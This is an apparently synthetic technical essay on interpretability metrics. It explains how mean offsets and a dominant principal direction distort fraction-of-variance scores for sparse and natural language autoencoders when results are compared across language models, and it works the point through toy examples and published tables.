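# Anisotropy and mean offsets as confounds when comparing reconstruction error across language models

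## Reconstruction scores and the variance they are divided by

At each layer, a language model represents each token of text (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers called an activation. People can't read activations directly, so interpretability researchers train a second model, an autoencoder, to compress each activation into a form a person can inspect and then rebuild the original numbers from that form alone. The difference between the original and rebuilt numbers is the reconstruction error, which papers mostly report as a fraction of how much the activations vary.

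Language models differ a great deal in how much their activations vary and in which directions, and dividing reconstruction error by the variance builds those differences into the score. If an autoencoder explains 95% of the variance in one model and 75% in another, some or all of the gap may come from those differences. The autoencoder may do equally well on both, so the scores alone don't show that the first model is easier to decompose.

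### Two ways to rebuild an activation

An activation x is a vector of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. The width d depends on the model. Among the open models measured in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), it is 768 for GPT-2, 2,048 for Pythia-1.4B and 8,192 for Llama-3.1-70B. Most of this work takes x from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. This vector carries the outputs of earlier layers to later ones.

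A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues scaled up in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an encoder computes one number per dictionary direction, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder multiplies each surviving number by its direction and adds up the results:

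$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, b is a learned constant vector, and training adjusts them all to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂. Delisle and Tan use 4d directions and k = 64, so a GPT-2 activation of 768 numbers becomes 64 coefficients chosen from 3,072. Other designs replace the fixed count with a learned threshold, so the number of active directions varies from token to token, and authors report its average, L0. In all of these designs, researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person could name.

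A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead encodes the activation as text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token's input vector in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, converts the description into a vector. Training again reduces the squared distance between this vector and the original activation. The verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning because its output is sampled text, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression.

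### Why squared error needs a denominator

Both methods minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², which sums the squared differences over all d coordinates. When two autoencoders are trained on the same layer of the same model, the one with the smaller error reconstructs the activations more closely. The error means very little when comparing different models, because it also grows with the number of coordinates and the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation and every reconstruction by ten makes the error a hundred times larger, though the decomposition is exactly as good as before. Scale can differ even within a single model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, report that raw activation lengths can vary over several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so they rescale the activations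 before training.

Delisle and Tan's measurements allow a comparison of two real models, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. Excluding the one direction in which each model's activations vary most, the SAE's mean squared error on ordinary tokens, which make up over 97% of the text, is 576 for GPT-2 and 385 for Pythia-1.4B. GPT-2 has the larger error even though it has well under half as many coordinates. The order reverses when the error is divided by the variance in those same directions, now over all tokens. The SAE leaves 14.1% of that variance unexplained in GPT-2 and 22.7% in Pythia-1.4B.

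The usual denominator is the error of a trivial competitor that ignores its input and always outputs the mean activation μ. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2}$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over tokens. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. A reconstruction worse than that scores above 1. Gao and colleagues report the same kind of ratio under the name normalized mean squared error.

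The fraction of variance explained is FVE = 1 − FVU, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always predicting the mean scores 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use FVE to score their NLAs, which typically reach 0.3–0.4 after a preliminary round of training on text summaries and 0.6–0.8 when training is finished.

A third score leaves the mean out. The uncentred normalized error divides by the squared length of the activation itself:

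$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}$$

The uncentred score divides the error by 𝔼‖x‖² instead of the variance. A score of 0 still means perfect reconstruction, but 1 means no better than outputting a vector of zeros, which is a weaker baseline than the mean, which FVU uses. Because 𝔼‖x‖² equals 𝔼‖x − μ‖² plus ‖μ‖², the uncentred score is never higher than FVU for the same reconstructions, and it is much lower when ‖μ‖² is large relative to the variance.

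Papers also use the same name for different formulas. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) defines FVU as Var(x − x̂)/Var(x). Taken literally, that numerator ignores any constant shift, so a reconstruction that missed every activation by the same vector would score a perfect 0, while the formula above counts the miss as error. This difference probably matters little, because a learned constant like b should keep such shifts small in a trained SAE.

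Preprocessing matters more. Lieberum and colleagues rescale all activations at a site by one fixed number, which cancels from the numerator and denominator and leaves FVU unchanged. Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation its mean coordinate and then scale it to unit length. The NLA work also scales each activation to unit length. Scaling each token by a different factor doesn't cancel, and it changes which tokens contribute most to the variance, so FVUs on unit-length and raw activations are scores on different data.

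### Where the variance lies

The denominator of FVU is a single number, but the variance it summarizes can differ by direction. For example, a toy model might have four two-dimensional activations: (3, 11), (3, 9), (−3, 11) and (−3, 9). Their mean is (0, 10), and the deviations from it are (±3, ±1). The covariance matrix contains the average products of these deviations, which are 9 for the first coordinate with itself, 1 for the second with itself, and 0 for the two together.

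Principal components are perpendicular directions along which the deviations are uncorrelated, ranked by variance. In the toy model they are the two axes. In a real model they don't align with the coordinate axes, and software finds them as the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The list of variances in descending order, here 9 and 1, is the spectrum. The variances sum to 10, the total variance 𝔼‖x − μ‖², which is the denominator of FVU. The top direction is PC1, and its share of the total variance, w1, is 9/10 = 0.9.

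The toy model is anisotropic, meaning uneven over directions, in both senses used in this literature. First, it has a mean offset. All four points sit far up the second axis, so as vectors from the origin they point in similar directions, with a cosine of at least 0.8 between any two. Second, its spectrum is unequal, since the points spread three times as far around their mean along one axis as along the other. Either property can occur alone. Subtracting the mean removes the offset but leaves the spectrum at 9 and 1. If the mean is kept and the deviations are changed to (±√5, ±√5), the total variance is still 10 and the vectors still point mostly the same way, but w1 drops to 0.5, the lowest value possible in two dimensions.

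Delisle and Tan call a model highly anisotropic based on its spectrum. In the middle layers they tested, w1 ranges from 69% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, largely because of massive activations (extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions). With a perfectly even spread across their 3,584 dimensions, w1 would be about 0.03% in both models.

### Equal errors, unequal scores

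FVU can rise because there is more error on top or because there is less variance underneath. For two models A and B, with mean squared errors E and total variances V,

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_A}{\mathrm{FVU}_B} = \frac{E_A / E_B}{V_A / V_B}$$

Let A be the toy model above, with variances 9 and 1, and let B have variances 1 and 1. Suppose an autoencoder for each leaves a mean squared error of 0.25 along each axis, or 0.5 in total. Then A has an FVU of 0.5/10 = 0.05 and B has an FVU of 0.5/2 = 0.25. A paper would report 95% of variance explained for A and 75% for B, a fivefold difference in the unexplained fraction, even though the errors are identical in every direction.

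In the real pair, both the error and the variance differ between the models. Averaged over all tokens, again without the top direction, the error is about 571 for GPT-2 and 379 for Pythia-1.4B. The reported scores imply variances of roughly 4,060 and 1,670. GPT-2 therefore has 1.5 times the error and 2.4 times the variance, which makes its score 0.62 times Pythia's. Neither the errors nor the scores can establish whether GPT-2's activations were actually reconstructed better.

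Gao and colleagues found that, with k held at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family need more dictionary directions to reach the same normalized error. They expected a more capable model to need more features, and that may well be the reason. But the result could also arise if variance spreads over more directions in the larger models, and normalized error alone can't separate the two explanations.

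Statisticians know the problem from R-squared, the share of variance in an outcome that a regression explains. FVE is the same ratio, with reconstructions in place of the regression's predictions. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, warned political scientists that an R-squared describes only the sample it came from. He describes two plots by the political scientist Christopher Achen in which the points lie equally close to the line, but R-squared is 0.2 in one and 0.5 in the other because the explanatory variable has more variance in the second. With the same slope and scatter, quadrupling that variance is enough to raise R-squared from 0.2 to 0.5. King's mock advice to anyone who only wants a high R-squared includes adding or deleting observations to increase the variance of the explanatory variable.

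He does accept one direct use of R-squared, which is comparing two equations that have the same dependent variable. Much ordinary work with autoencoders falls under this exception, because two SAEs scored on the same activations share a denominator, and their FVUs rank them exactly as their raw errors would. Comparisons across language models do not, because the denominator differs from one model to the other.

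The older remedy, reporting the error without dividing it by the variance, doesn't transfer to language models. *The R-Squared* (1991) reviews the critics of R-squared, including Hanushek and Jackson, who in 1977 urged extreme caution in comparing it across data sets, and Achen, who by 1982 wanted to replace it with the standard error of the regression. That error is in the units of the outcome, so the remedy works when both outcomes are measured in the same unit, such as dollars or votes. The activations of GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B have no common unit, which is why their reconstruction errors are divided by the variance.

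### What equal quality could mean

We need some idea of what equal quality would be before we can say that a gap in scores reflects no real difference in quality. Quality here means only fidelity, not whether the dictionary directions are useful to a person. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that gains on fidelity and similar proxy measures don't reliably improve practical performance. Fidelity itself can be defined in three ways.

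It can mean that the autoencoders have the same error along each matched direction. The toy models A and B are equal in this sense, so the gap between 0.05 and 0.25 is then entirely an artefact. This definition is hard to apply because it requires a common unit for the two models and a way to pair their directions, and models of different widths don't have the same number of directions.

It can mean equal skill against a baseline, that is, removing the same fraction of the variance. By this measure A's autoencoder is better overall, since it got the error down to 0.5, whereas always predicting the mean would have given an error of 10. Its advantage is entirely along PC1, where it leaves 0.25/9, or about 3%, of the variance. Along the other axis it leaves 25%, the same as B's autoencoder leaves along both axes. If each autoencoder had removed 90% of the variance along every axis, both models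 would have had an FVU of 0.10, with an error of 1.0 in A and 0.2 in B. Anyone comparing by skill therefore also has to specify whether they mean skill in total or along each direction.

It can also mean equal effect on the language model. Researchers measure this by replacing the activation with its reconstruction, letting the model run on, and recording how much its next-token loss rises. This rise is the splice cost. Measuring it doesn't require matching directions, but its units are only nearly comparable across models, because models that split text into different tokens face prediction tasks of different difficulty. Splice cost can also disagree with FVU. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention and MLP sublayers, which are added to that stream. FVU was roughly comparable across the three sites, but the residual-stream SAEs consistently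 raised the loss more. The researchers conjecture that one sublayer's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large relative error in it does little harm downstream.

A reconstruction's effect on the model's loss also depends on a denominator when it is expressed as a percentage. To compute the common score, loss recovered, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and place the resulting loss on a scale from the loss with the activation set to zero (0%) to the intact model's loss (100%). Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that a poor reconstruction can still score well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million directions, scores 98.2%, but using its reconstructions raises GPT-4's loss to what they estimate a model would reach with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

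## How a large mean vector changes the score

Like loss recovered, the uncentred normalized error measures a reconstruction against a baseline of zeros. If the mean vector is long, almost any reconstruction beats that baseline. Much of the improvement over the baseline then comes from reproducing the mean, which is the same for every token. The size of this contribution differs between language models, so it can change which of two models looks easier to reconstruct.

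### Splitting the squared length

Writing each activation as x = μ + δ, where δ is the token's deviation from the mean, shows why the average squared length splits into the two parts given earlier. The deviations average to zero, so the cross term 2μ·δ drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|^2$$

Let m be the mean's share of the average squared length, ‖μ‖²/𝔼‖x‖². The variance makes up the remaining 1 − m, and for any given set of reconstructions

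$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2} = \mathrm{FVU}\times(1-m)$$

Toy model A from the previous section has its mean at (0, 10) and a total variance of 10. Its average squared length is 110, so m is 0.91. The autoencoder with an FVU of 0.05 has an uncentred error of about 0.0045. An autoencoder that always output the mean would have an uncentred error of 0.09, which a careless author could describe as explaining 91% of the activation.

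A difference in m can reverse the ranking of two autoencoders. If m is 0.9 in the first language model and 0.1 in the second, and the autoencoders reach FVUs of 0.5 and 0.3, the second autoencoder explains more of its model's variance. But the uncentred errors are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the first looks more than five times better. With these values of m, the first autoencoder has the lower uncentred error unless its FVU is at least nine times the second's.

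There is a good argument that an SAE trained on raw activations should get no credit for reconstructing the mean. Suppose we add the same fixed vector to every activation and to the learned constant b of a trained TopK SAE. The encoder subtracts b, so it computes the same coefficients as before. The decoder adds b back, so the reconstruction errors don't change, and the variance of the activations doesn't change either. The shifted SAE has the same dictionary, sparsity and FVU, but a long enough added vector makes its uncentred error arbitrarily small.

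### Activations of unit length

The argument fails when activations are scaled to unit length, as they are in the NLA work. Adding a fixed vector before scaling lengthens every activation, so dividing by that length shrinks the deviations.

Call the scaled activation u. Its squared length is always 1, so the uncentred error is simply the mean squared error, L. The mean's share also acquires a geometric meaning. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and for two activations drawn independently it averages to ‖ū‖², where ū is the mean of the scaled activations. If c is this average cosine, the variance is 1 − c and

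$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{1-c}$$

Suppose L is 0.15 in two models. With a zero baseline, both reconstructions explain 85%. With a mean baseline, the model with c = 0.2 has an FVE of 1 − 0.15/0.8, or 0.81, while the model with c = 0.7 has an FVE of 1 − 0.15/0.3, or 0.50. A large offset therefore inflates a model's score under a zero baseline and, for the same L, sharply lowers it under a mean baseline.

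Calling the second model's lower FVE unfair assumes that the two models should have the same L, and I see no general reason why they should. If an autoencoder always recovers a fixed fraction of each deviation, L shrinks along with the variance and FVE stays the same. The second model would then match the first model's FVE of 0.81 with an L of 0.056. It scores lower only to the extent that some of the error doesn't shrink with the deviations, for example because the autoencoder has limited absolute precision.

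Scaling to unit length also changes how the variance is distributed across directions. In toy model A, the variances along the two axes are 9 and 1 before scaling and about 0.085 and 0.00006 after, a ratio of roughly 1,300 to 1. The second axis loses far more variance because it is the direction of the mean, so moving along it mostly changes an activation's length, which scaling removes. The average cosine c (0.915) is close to m (0.909) here because the four activations have similar lengths. If a few activations are much longer than the rest, m can be far from c, since the long ones dominate m while every activation counts equally in c.

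### What the published NLA scores leave out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plot FVE, using the formula above, for NLAs on three Claude models. Each NLA was trained on the same data, at a layer two-thirds of the way through its model. Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 have similar curves. Opus 4.6 has a lower FVE throughout, even though its NLA does best on four of the five tasks that test whether the explanations contain known information.

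A larger mean offset in Opus 4.6 could produce this pattern by itself. If c were 0.40 for a Haiku model and 0.55 for Opus, an L of 0.15 would give FVEs of 0.75 and 0.67. These values of c are hypothetical because the paper doesn't give the baseline variance of any Claude model. Training differences could equally explain the gap, since the three runs differed in length and in compute per step. The researchers advise against reading the curves as a controlled comparison across model scale. They call FVE a "model-agnostic measure of training progress", which is reasonable for following one run but easy to misread as meaning that scores are comparable across models.

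The model cards (the pages that describe a released model) for the open NLAs released with the paper also list an FVE on training text but no baseline. The FVE is 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B (kitft, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*), 0.763 for Gemma-3-27B (*nla gemma3 27b L41 av*), and 0.80 for Llama-3.3-70B (*kitft/Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av*, 2026). Without c, readers cannot tell whether these similar scores reflect similar underlying errors.

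Independent developers who trained their own NLAs have published more baselines. *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, by ceselder, gives a baseline of 0.6269 on normalized activations, so c is about 0.37. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, also by ceselder, lists the held-out FVE beside the training reward, which is the negative reconstruction error. Dividing the error by 1 − FVE recovers the baseline, which is about 0.45 both at the start of training (0.210/0.470) and at step 100 (0.123/0.274). If the errors are on unit-length vectors, c is about 0.55. The card doesn't confirm this, and its extraction settings list no activation normalization, so that value is tentative. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, by AlexWortega, gives a predict-the-mean baseline of 0.78.

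| Language model and layer | Baseline error | Implied c | Error L | 1 − L | Reported FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, layer 20 | 0.627, stated | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, layer 42 | 0.45, inferred | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.775 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, layer 18 | 0.78, stated | 0.22 or 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.353 |

The Gemma-4 figure is the peak of its run, the Qwen3.6 figure is from step 590, and the errors are calculated from the baselines and FVEs. Gemma-4's error is 2.8 times Qwen3.6's, but its unexplained fraction is only twice as large, because Qwen3.6 has less variance to explain. If Gemma-4's error were divided by Qwen3.6's baseline, its FVE would drop from 0.555 to 0.38. These figures can't be used to rank the two models, since the runs differed in training and the Gemma-4 evaluation used only 20 prompts, with an uncertainty that ceselder puts at about five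 percentage points. If the Qwen3.6 errors are on unit-length vectors, the denominators differ by about 40% between two models of similar size at the same relative depth. On the Qwen3.6 card, ceselder gives this as the reason FVE is not comparable across base models.

### A mean that has also been scaled

Qwen3-1.7B has two possible values of c because "predicting the mean" is ambiguous. The mean of many unit vectors has length √c, which is less than 1 because the vectors partly cancel. Predicting this mean without rescaling it gives an error of 1 − c. Some code first rescales the mean to unit length, which always gives a larger error, 2(1 − √c). A larger baseline error means a higher FVE for the same reconstructions.

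For Gemma-4, the stretched mean would have an error of 0.78 instead of 0.627. This would raise FVEs of 51–55%, where the run levelled off, by about nine points. That fits ceselder's warning that a "mean-norm" baseline would give scores about ten points higher, though the card doesn't define the term.

AlexWortega labels the Qwen3-1.7B scores as mean-norm too. If the label has the same meaning there, c is 0.37, the variance is 0.63, and the FVE of 0.353 falls to 0.20 under the paper's definition. If the baseline is the ordinary variance, c is 0.22 and the FVE stays at 0.353. The same card lists a mean-norm FVE of about 0.375 for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, half the figure on that NLA's own card. Stretching the mean can't explain the lower figure, because it raises scores. I suspect 0.375 was measured before the reinforcement learning, because it falls in the range the paper gives for that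 stage.

Scaling the reconstruction causes a smaller problem. According to ToolHunter's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a third-party summary of the released code, the code scales both vectors before comparing them, so the error is 2(1 − cos) and depends only on direction. But an uncertain predictor should output a shorter vector. If the reconstruction has an average cosine of a with the target, its best length is a, which gives an error of 1 − a². Forcing it to length 1 adds (1 − a)². At a = 0.85, that raises the error only from 0.28 to 0.30. For a constant prediction in a model with c = 0.37, it lowers FVE from 0 to −0.24. An NLA that has learned nothing about individual tokens therefore scores below zero, unless the baseline vector is scaled the same way.

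### Means from different text

A mean depends on the text that produced it, and the text behind the baseline may not be the text behind the error. If a researcher takes the baseline mean ν from a training corpus and scores an autoencoder on other text with mean μ, the denominator becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-\nu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|^2 + \|\mu-\nu\|^2$$

The mismatch can only enlarge the denominator and raise FVE, and it raises FVE more when the variance is small. With L at 0.15 and a squared shift of 0.05, FVE rises from 0.50 to 0.57 for the model with c = 0.7 and from 0.81 to 0.82 for the model with c = 0.2. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by taking the mean over the evaluation text, which gives the smallest possible denominator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues define the mean over the same distribution as the activations but don't specify which text they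 used to compute it.

Mixing kinds of text affects the score even when the mean matches. If a fraction p of the activations come from chats and the rest from web pages, and the two groups' means are a distance D apart, the difference between the groups adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance. An NLA should recover that part easily, because mentioning that the text is a chat is enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their Claude NLAs on about 95% pretraining-like text, with the rest from transcripts, but gave chat data a weight of 50% in the reinforcement learning for the open models. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0475 in the first mix and 0.25 in the second. If they measured FVE on the same mixes, the open models had about five times as much of this easy variance for a given D. The effect on FVE depends on D, which the paper doesn't report.

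The numerator has its own version of the problem. Let e be the reconstruction error x − x̂. Its average squared length splits just as the activation's does:

$$\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}e\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e-\mathbb{E}e\|^2$$

A formula with Var(x − x̂) in the numerator, like the one in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, keeps only the second term, the variance of the error. In toy model A, which has an error of 0.5, shifting every reconstruction by one unit along the second axis raises the error to 1.5 and FVU from 0.05 to 0.15, while the centred version stays at 0.05.

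The learned constant b keeps such shifts small on the training text, but may not on new text. An SAE trained on web pages learns a b that fits web pages, so its reconstructions of chats may all be off by roughly the same vector, unless some dictionary directions compensate. This constant error changes the language model's input at every token, so a score that leaves it out understates the damage. Anyone who excludes it should report it separately.

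### Training on one score and reporting another

Many researchers train on an uncentred error and report a centred one. This is mostly harmless for a single model, but not when several models share a loss. With a single model, the denominator of a pooled score (total error divided by total variance or total squared length) doesn't depend on the autoencoder, so the same autoencoder minimises both versions.

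Ognev and colleagues train one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters, with a separate encoder and decoder for each, and report that it keeps 96.6% of the explained variance of four separate SAEs. Their training loss divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation vector, without subtracting the mean, and averages the result over the four models. But they report pooled FVE, which does subtract the mean. They also use the mean as the baseline for loss recovered, replacing activations with the dataset's mean vector where Gao and colleagues used zeros.

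The training loss gives less weight to a model with a large offset. If m is 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in another, lowering FVU by 0.1 reduces the first model's uncentred error by about 0.01 and the second's by about 0.09. These figures are approximate because the division happens token by token. Where the models compete for dictionary directions, training will favour the second. To cope with activation scales that differ by three orders of magnitude, the researchers normalize each model's contribution to the choice of directions. This stops the largest activations from dominating the choice, but it doesn't correct the weights in the loss. The researchers don't report mean shares for their four models, so the effect could be negligible or substantial.

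Averaging activations before reconstructing them can also increase the mean's share of their squared length. To cover long transcripts with less compute, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA on Qwen3-8B that can read the average of up to 256 consecutive activations, each first scaled to unit length. Averaging w independent unit vectors leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by w. With c = 0.4 and w = 16, the variance falls from 0.6 to 0.0375, and the mean's share of the squared length rises from 40% to 91%. An error of 0.05, which would be very good on single activations, is then worse than the 0.0375 from predicting the mean. The real variance falls more slowly because consecutive tokens resemble one another, but any improvement in raw error at wider windows would still come largely from the averaging. Bazzani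 and Mossing avoid this problem by comparing widths on what the explanations reveal.

### Where the offset comes from, and how large it is

The residual stream is a running sum, so its mean at any layer is the average token embedding plus the average output of every earlier attention and MLP sublayer. A sublayer contributes to the offset whenever its outputs don't average to zero, whether because it has a learned bias or because it writes a similar vector at most tokens. When these averages point in similar directions, the offset grows with depth.

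Researchers noticed large common vectors well before SAEs. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2018) studied word vectors, which represent each word with one vector regardless of context. They found a shared mean up to half as long as the average vector, so m is at most a quarter. Removing this mean and a few dominant directions improved results on standard language tasks.

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Jun Gao and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation for the mean offset in the embeddings of text-generating models. At most training steps, a rare word is not the correct next word, so the loss pushes its embedding away from the model's current hidden state. Hidden states share a common component, so this pushes the embeddings of rare words in roughly the same direction, and they end up in a narrow cone. The explanation doesn't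 directly account for an offset in the middle of the residual stream, where SAEs and NLAs usually operate.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine, c, between randomly chosen words in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In GPT-2's last layer, it was close to 1. At c = 0.99, a reconstruction score that uses unit-length vectors and a baseline of zeros would be nearly useless, because predicting the mean would already score 99%. The average was much lower in GPT-2's middle layers, so comparing two models at mismatched depths could produce a difference in c that comes mostly from the choice of layer.

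The recent values in the table above, all from about two-thirds of the way through the model, range from 0.22 to 0.55. They come from three model cards by individual developers, with different text and partly uncertain definitions, so they are only a rough guide to current models. But the range is wide enough to matter, since at an L of 0.15, FVE would be 0.81 at the bottom and 0.67 at the top.

In raw activations, very large values at a few tokens add little to the mean offset compared with what they add to the variance, however extreme they are. If a coordinate equals S at a fraction p of tokens and zero elsewhere, its mean is pS and its average square is pS². The squared mean is p²S², which is a fraction p of the average square. A spike at 1% of tokens therefore puts 99% of its average square into the variance, and subtracting the mean removes only the other 1%.

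## How one dominant direction hides error in the others

FVU subtracts the mean, but it still pools the variance over all directions. In some language models, nearly all of that variance lies along the top direction, PC1. FVU then mostly measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs PC1, and it can be close to zero even when a third of the variance in the other directions is unexplained.

### FVU as a weighted average

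Take any d perpendicular directions of unit length, v₁ to v_d. Along direction i, the activations have a variance λᵢ and the reconstruction leaves a mean squared error εᵢ:

$$\lambda_i = \mathbb{E}\,[v_i\cdot(x-\mu)]^2, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \mathbb{E}\,[v_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})]^2$$

Squared lengths add up over perpendicular directions, so the total error is the sum of the εᵢ and the total variance is the sum of the λᵢ. Writing wᵢ for direction i's share of the total variance gives

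$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \varepsilon_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\lambda_i}$$

The ratio εᵢ/λᵢ is the fraction of variance left unexplained along direction i, and FVU is the average of these fractions, weighted by each direction's share of the total variance. In toy model A, the fractions are 0.028 and 0.25 and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The unexplained fraction is nine times larger along the second axis, but that axis has a ninth of the first axis's weight, so each contributes 0.025 to the FVU of 0.05.

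*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines FVE in nearly this form, with sums over the activation's own coordinates. Any other set of perpendicular directions would give the same total. An unweighted average of the unexplained fractions, however, can change with the choice of directions. For toy model A, it is 0.14 along the original axes. Along axes rotated by 45 degrees, both variances are 5 and (if the errors are uncorrelated) both fractions are 0.05, so their average is also 0.05. For predictions with several outputs, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2 score* offers weighted and unweighted averages, and the unweighted one is the default. Researchers who run the default on raw activations therefore get a number that isn't FVE and depends on the coordinate system.

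### Separating PC1 from the rest

Delisle and Tan group the terms of the weighted average into PC1 and everything else:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}$$

The last factor, content FVU, is the error outside PC1 divided by the variance outside PC1. "Content" is their name for that part of the activation, and the formula doesn't depend on whether PC1 means anything. If the autoencoder rebuilds PC1 almost exactly, the first term nearly vanishes and

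$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w_1}$$

With w1 at 0.9, the content error is ten times the reported one. With w1 at 0.99 it is a hundred times.

The shortcut attributes all of the error to the directions outside PC1, so it can overstate content FVU but never understate it. Multiplying its result by 1 − s gives the exact value, where s is the fraction of the squared error along PC1. In toy model A, s is one half, so the shortcut gives 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, twice the true 0.25. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, s is below 0.3% and the shortcut is accurate to within 0.2%. For someone else's autoencoder, a published FVU and a value of w1 give only an upper limit on content FVU unless the error along PC1 is also published.

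The formula also gives a baseline. A reconstruction that is exact along PC1 and outputs the mean in every other direction carries one number per token and has an FVU of 1 − w1.

### Nine models in two orders

Delisle and Tan computed both scores for nine language models. They trained their TopK SAEs (k = 64, with 4d directions) on five million activations from each model's middle layer, using text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They computed the scores on 200,000 tokens of its test split and averaged each score over three to five SAEs that started from different random weights. The table lists the models from lowest to highest total FVU (the ordinary score), with ranks in brackets.

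| Model | Width d | w1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 99.888% | 0.00037 (1) | 0.330 (9) | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 96.850% | 0.0044 (2) | 0.141 (2) | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 96.738% | 0.0083 (3) | 0.255 (7) | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 96.206% | 0.0086 (4) | 0.227 (6) | 26.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 93.096% | 0.0103 (5) | 0.149 (3) | 14.5 |
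| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 95.501% | 0.0128 (6) | 0.284 (8) | 22.2 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 81.918% | 0.0204 (7) | 0.113 (1) | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 77.575% | 0.0467 (8) | 0.208 (4) | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 69.286% | 0.0667 (9) | 0.217 (5) | 3.3 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the lowest total FVU by a wide margin. But only 0.112% of its variance lies outside PC1, so its content FVU is 0.00037/0.00112, or 0.33, the highest of the nine models. An author could truthfully report that the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance, even though it misses a third of the variance outside PC1. Pythia-70M moves in the opposite direction, from the seventh-lowest total FVU to the lowest content FVU.

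In Qwen, a reconstruction can get a very low total FVU by capturing only PC1. The one-number baseline, which rebuilds PC1 alone, would have an FVU of 0.00112, lower than the trained SAEs reach in any of the other eight models. In Gemma-2-9B, the same baseline would have an FVU of 0.31.

Across the nine models in the table, the rank correlation between total and content FVU is −0.33, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Of the 36 pairs of models, 22 swap places between the two rankings. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and without Qwen the correlation is −0.05. The more cautious reading is that total FVU gives almost no information about which model's content the SAE reconstructs better.

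Total FVU tracks w1 closely. Sorting the models by the share of variance outside PC1, which requires no SAE, gives the same order as total FVU except that Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B swap places (a rank correlation of 0.98). Across the nine models, total FVU varies by a factor of 180 and the share outside PC1 by a factor of 274, while content FVU varies by a factor of only 2.9.

The choice of score can change a conclusion about scale. Across four Pythia models, content FVU rises with each increase in size, from 0.113 at 70M to 0.284 at 6.9B. Total FVU falls from 0.020 at 70M to 0.010 at 160M and 0.0086 at 1.4B, which makes activations look easier to decompose as models grow, then rises to 0.013 at 6.9B.

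When w1 is close to 1, converting one score to the other requires knowing w1 to several digits. Rounding Qwen's w1 to 99.9% changes the estimated content FVU from 0.33 to 0.37, and rounding it to 99.8% would give 0.19. The value of w1 also varies with the text. On a smaller validation sample, Qwen's SAEs had a total FVU of 0.00040, about 8% higher than on the test split, but a content FVU of 0.323, which was 2% lower.

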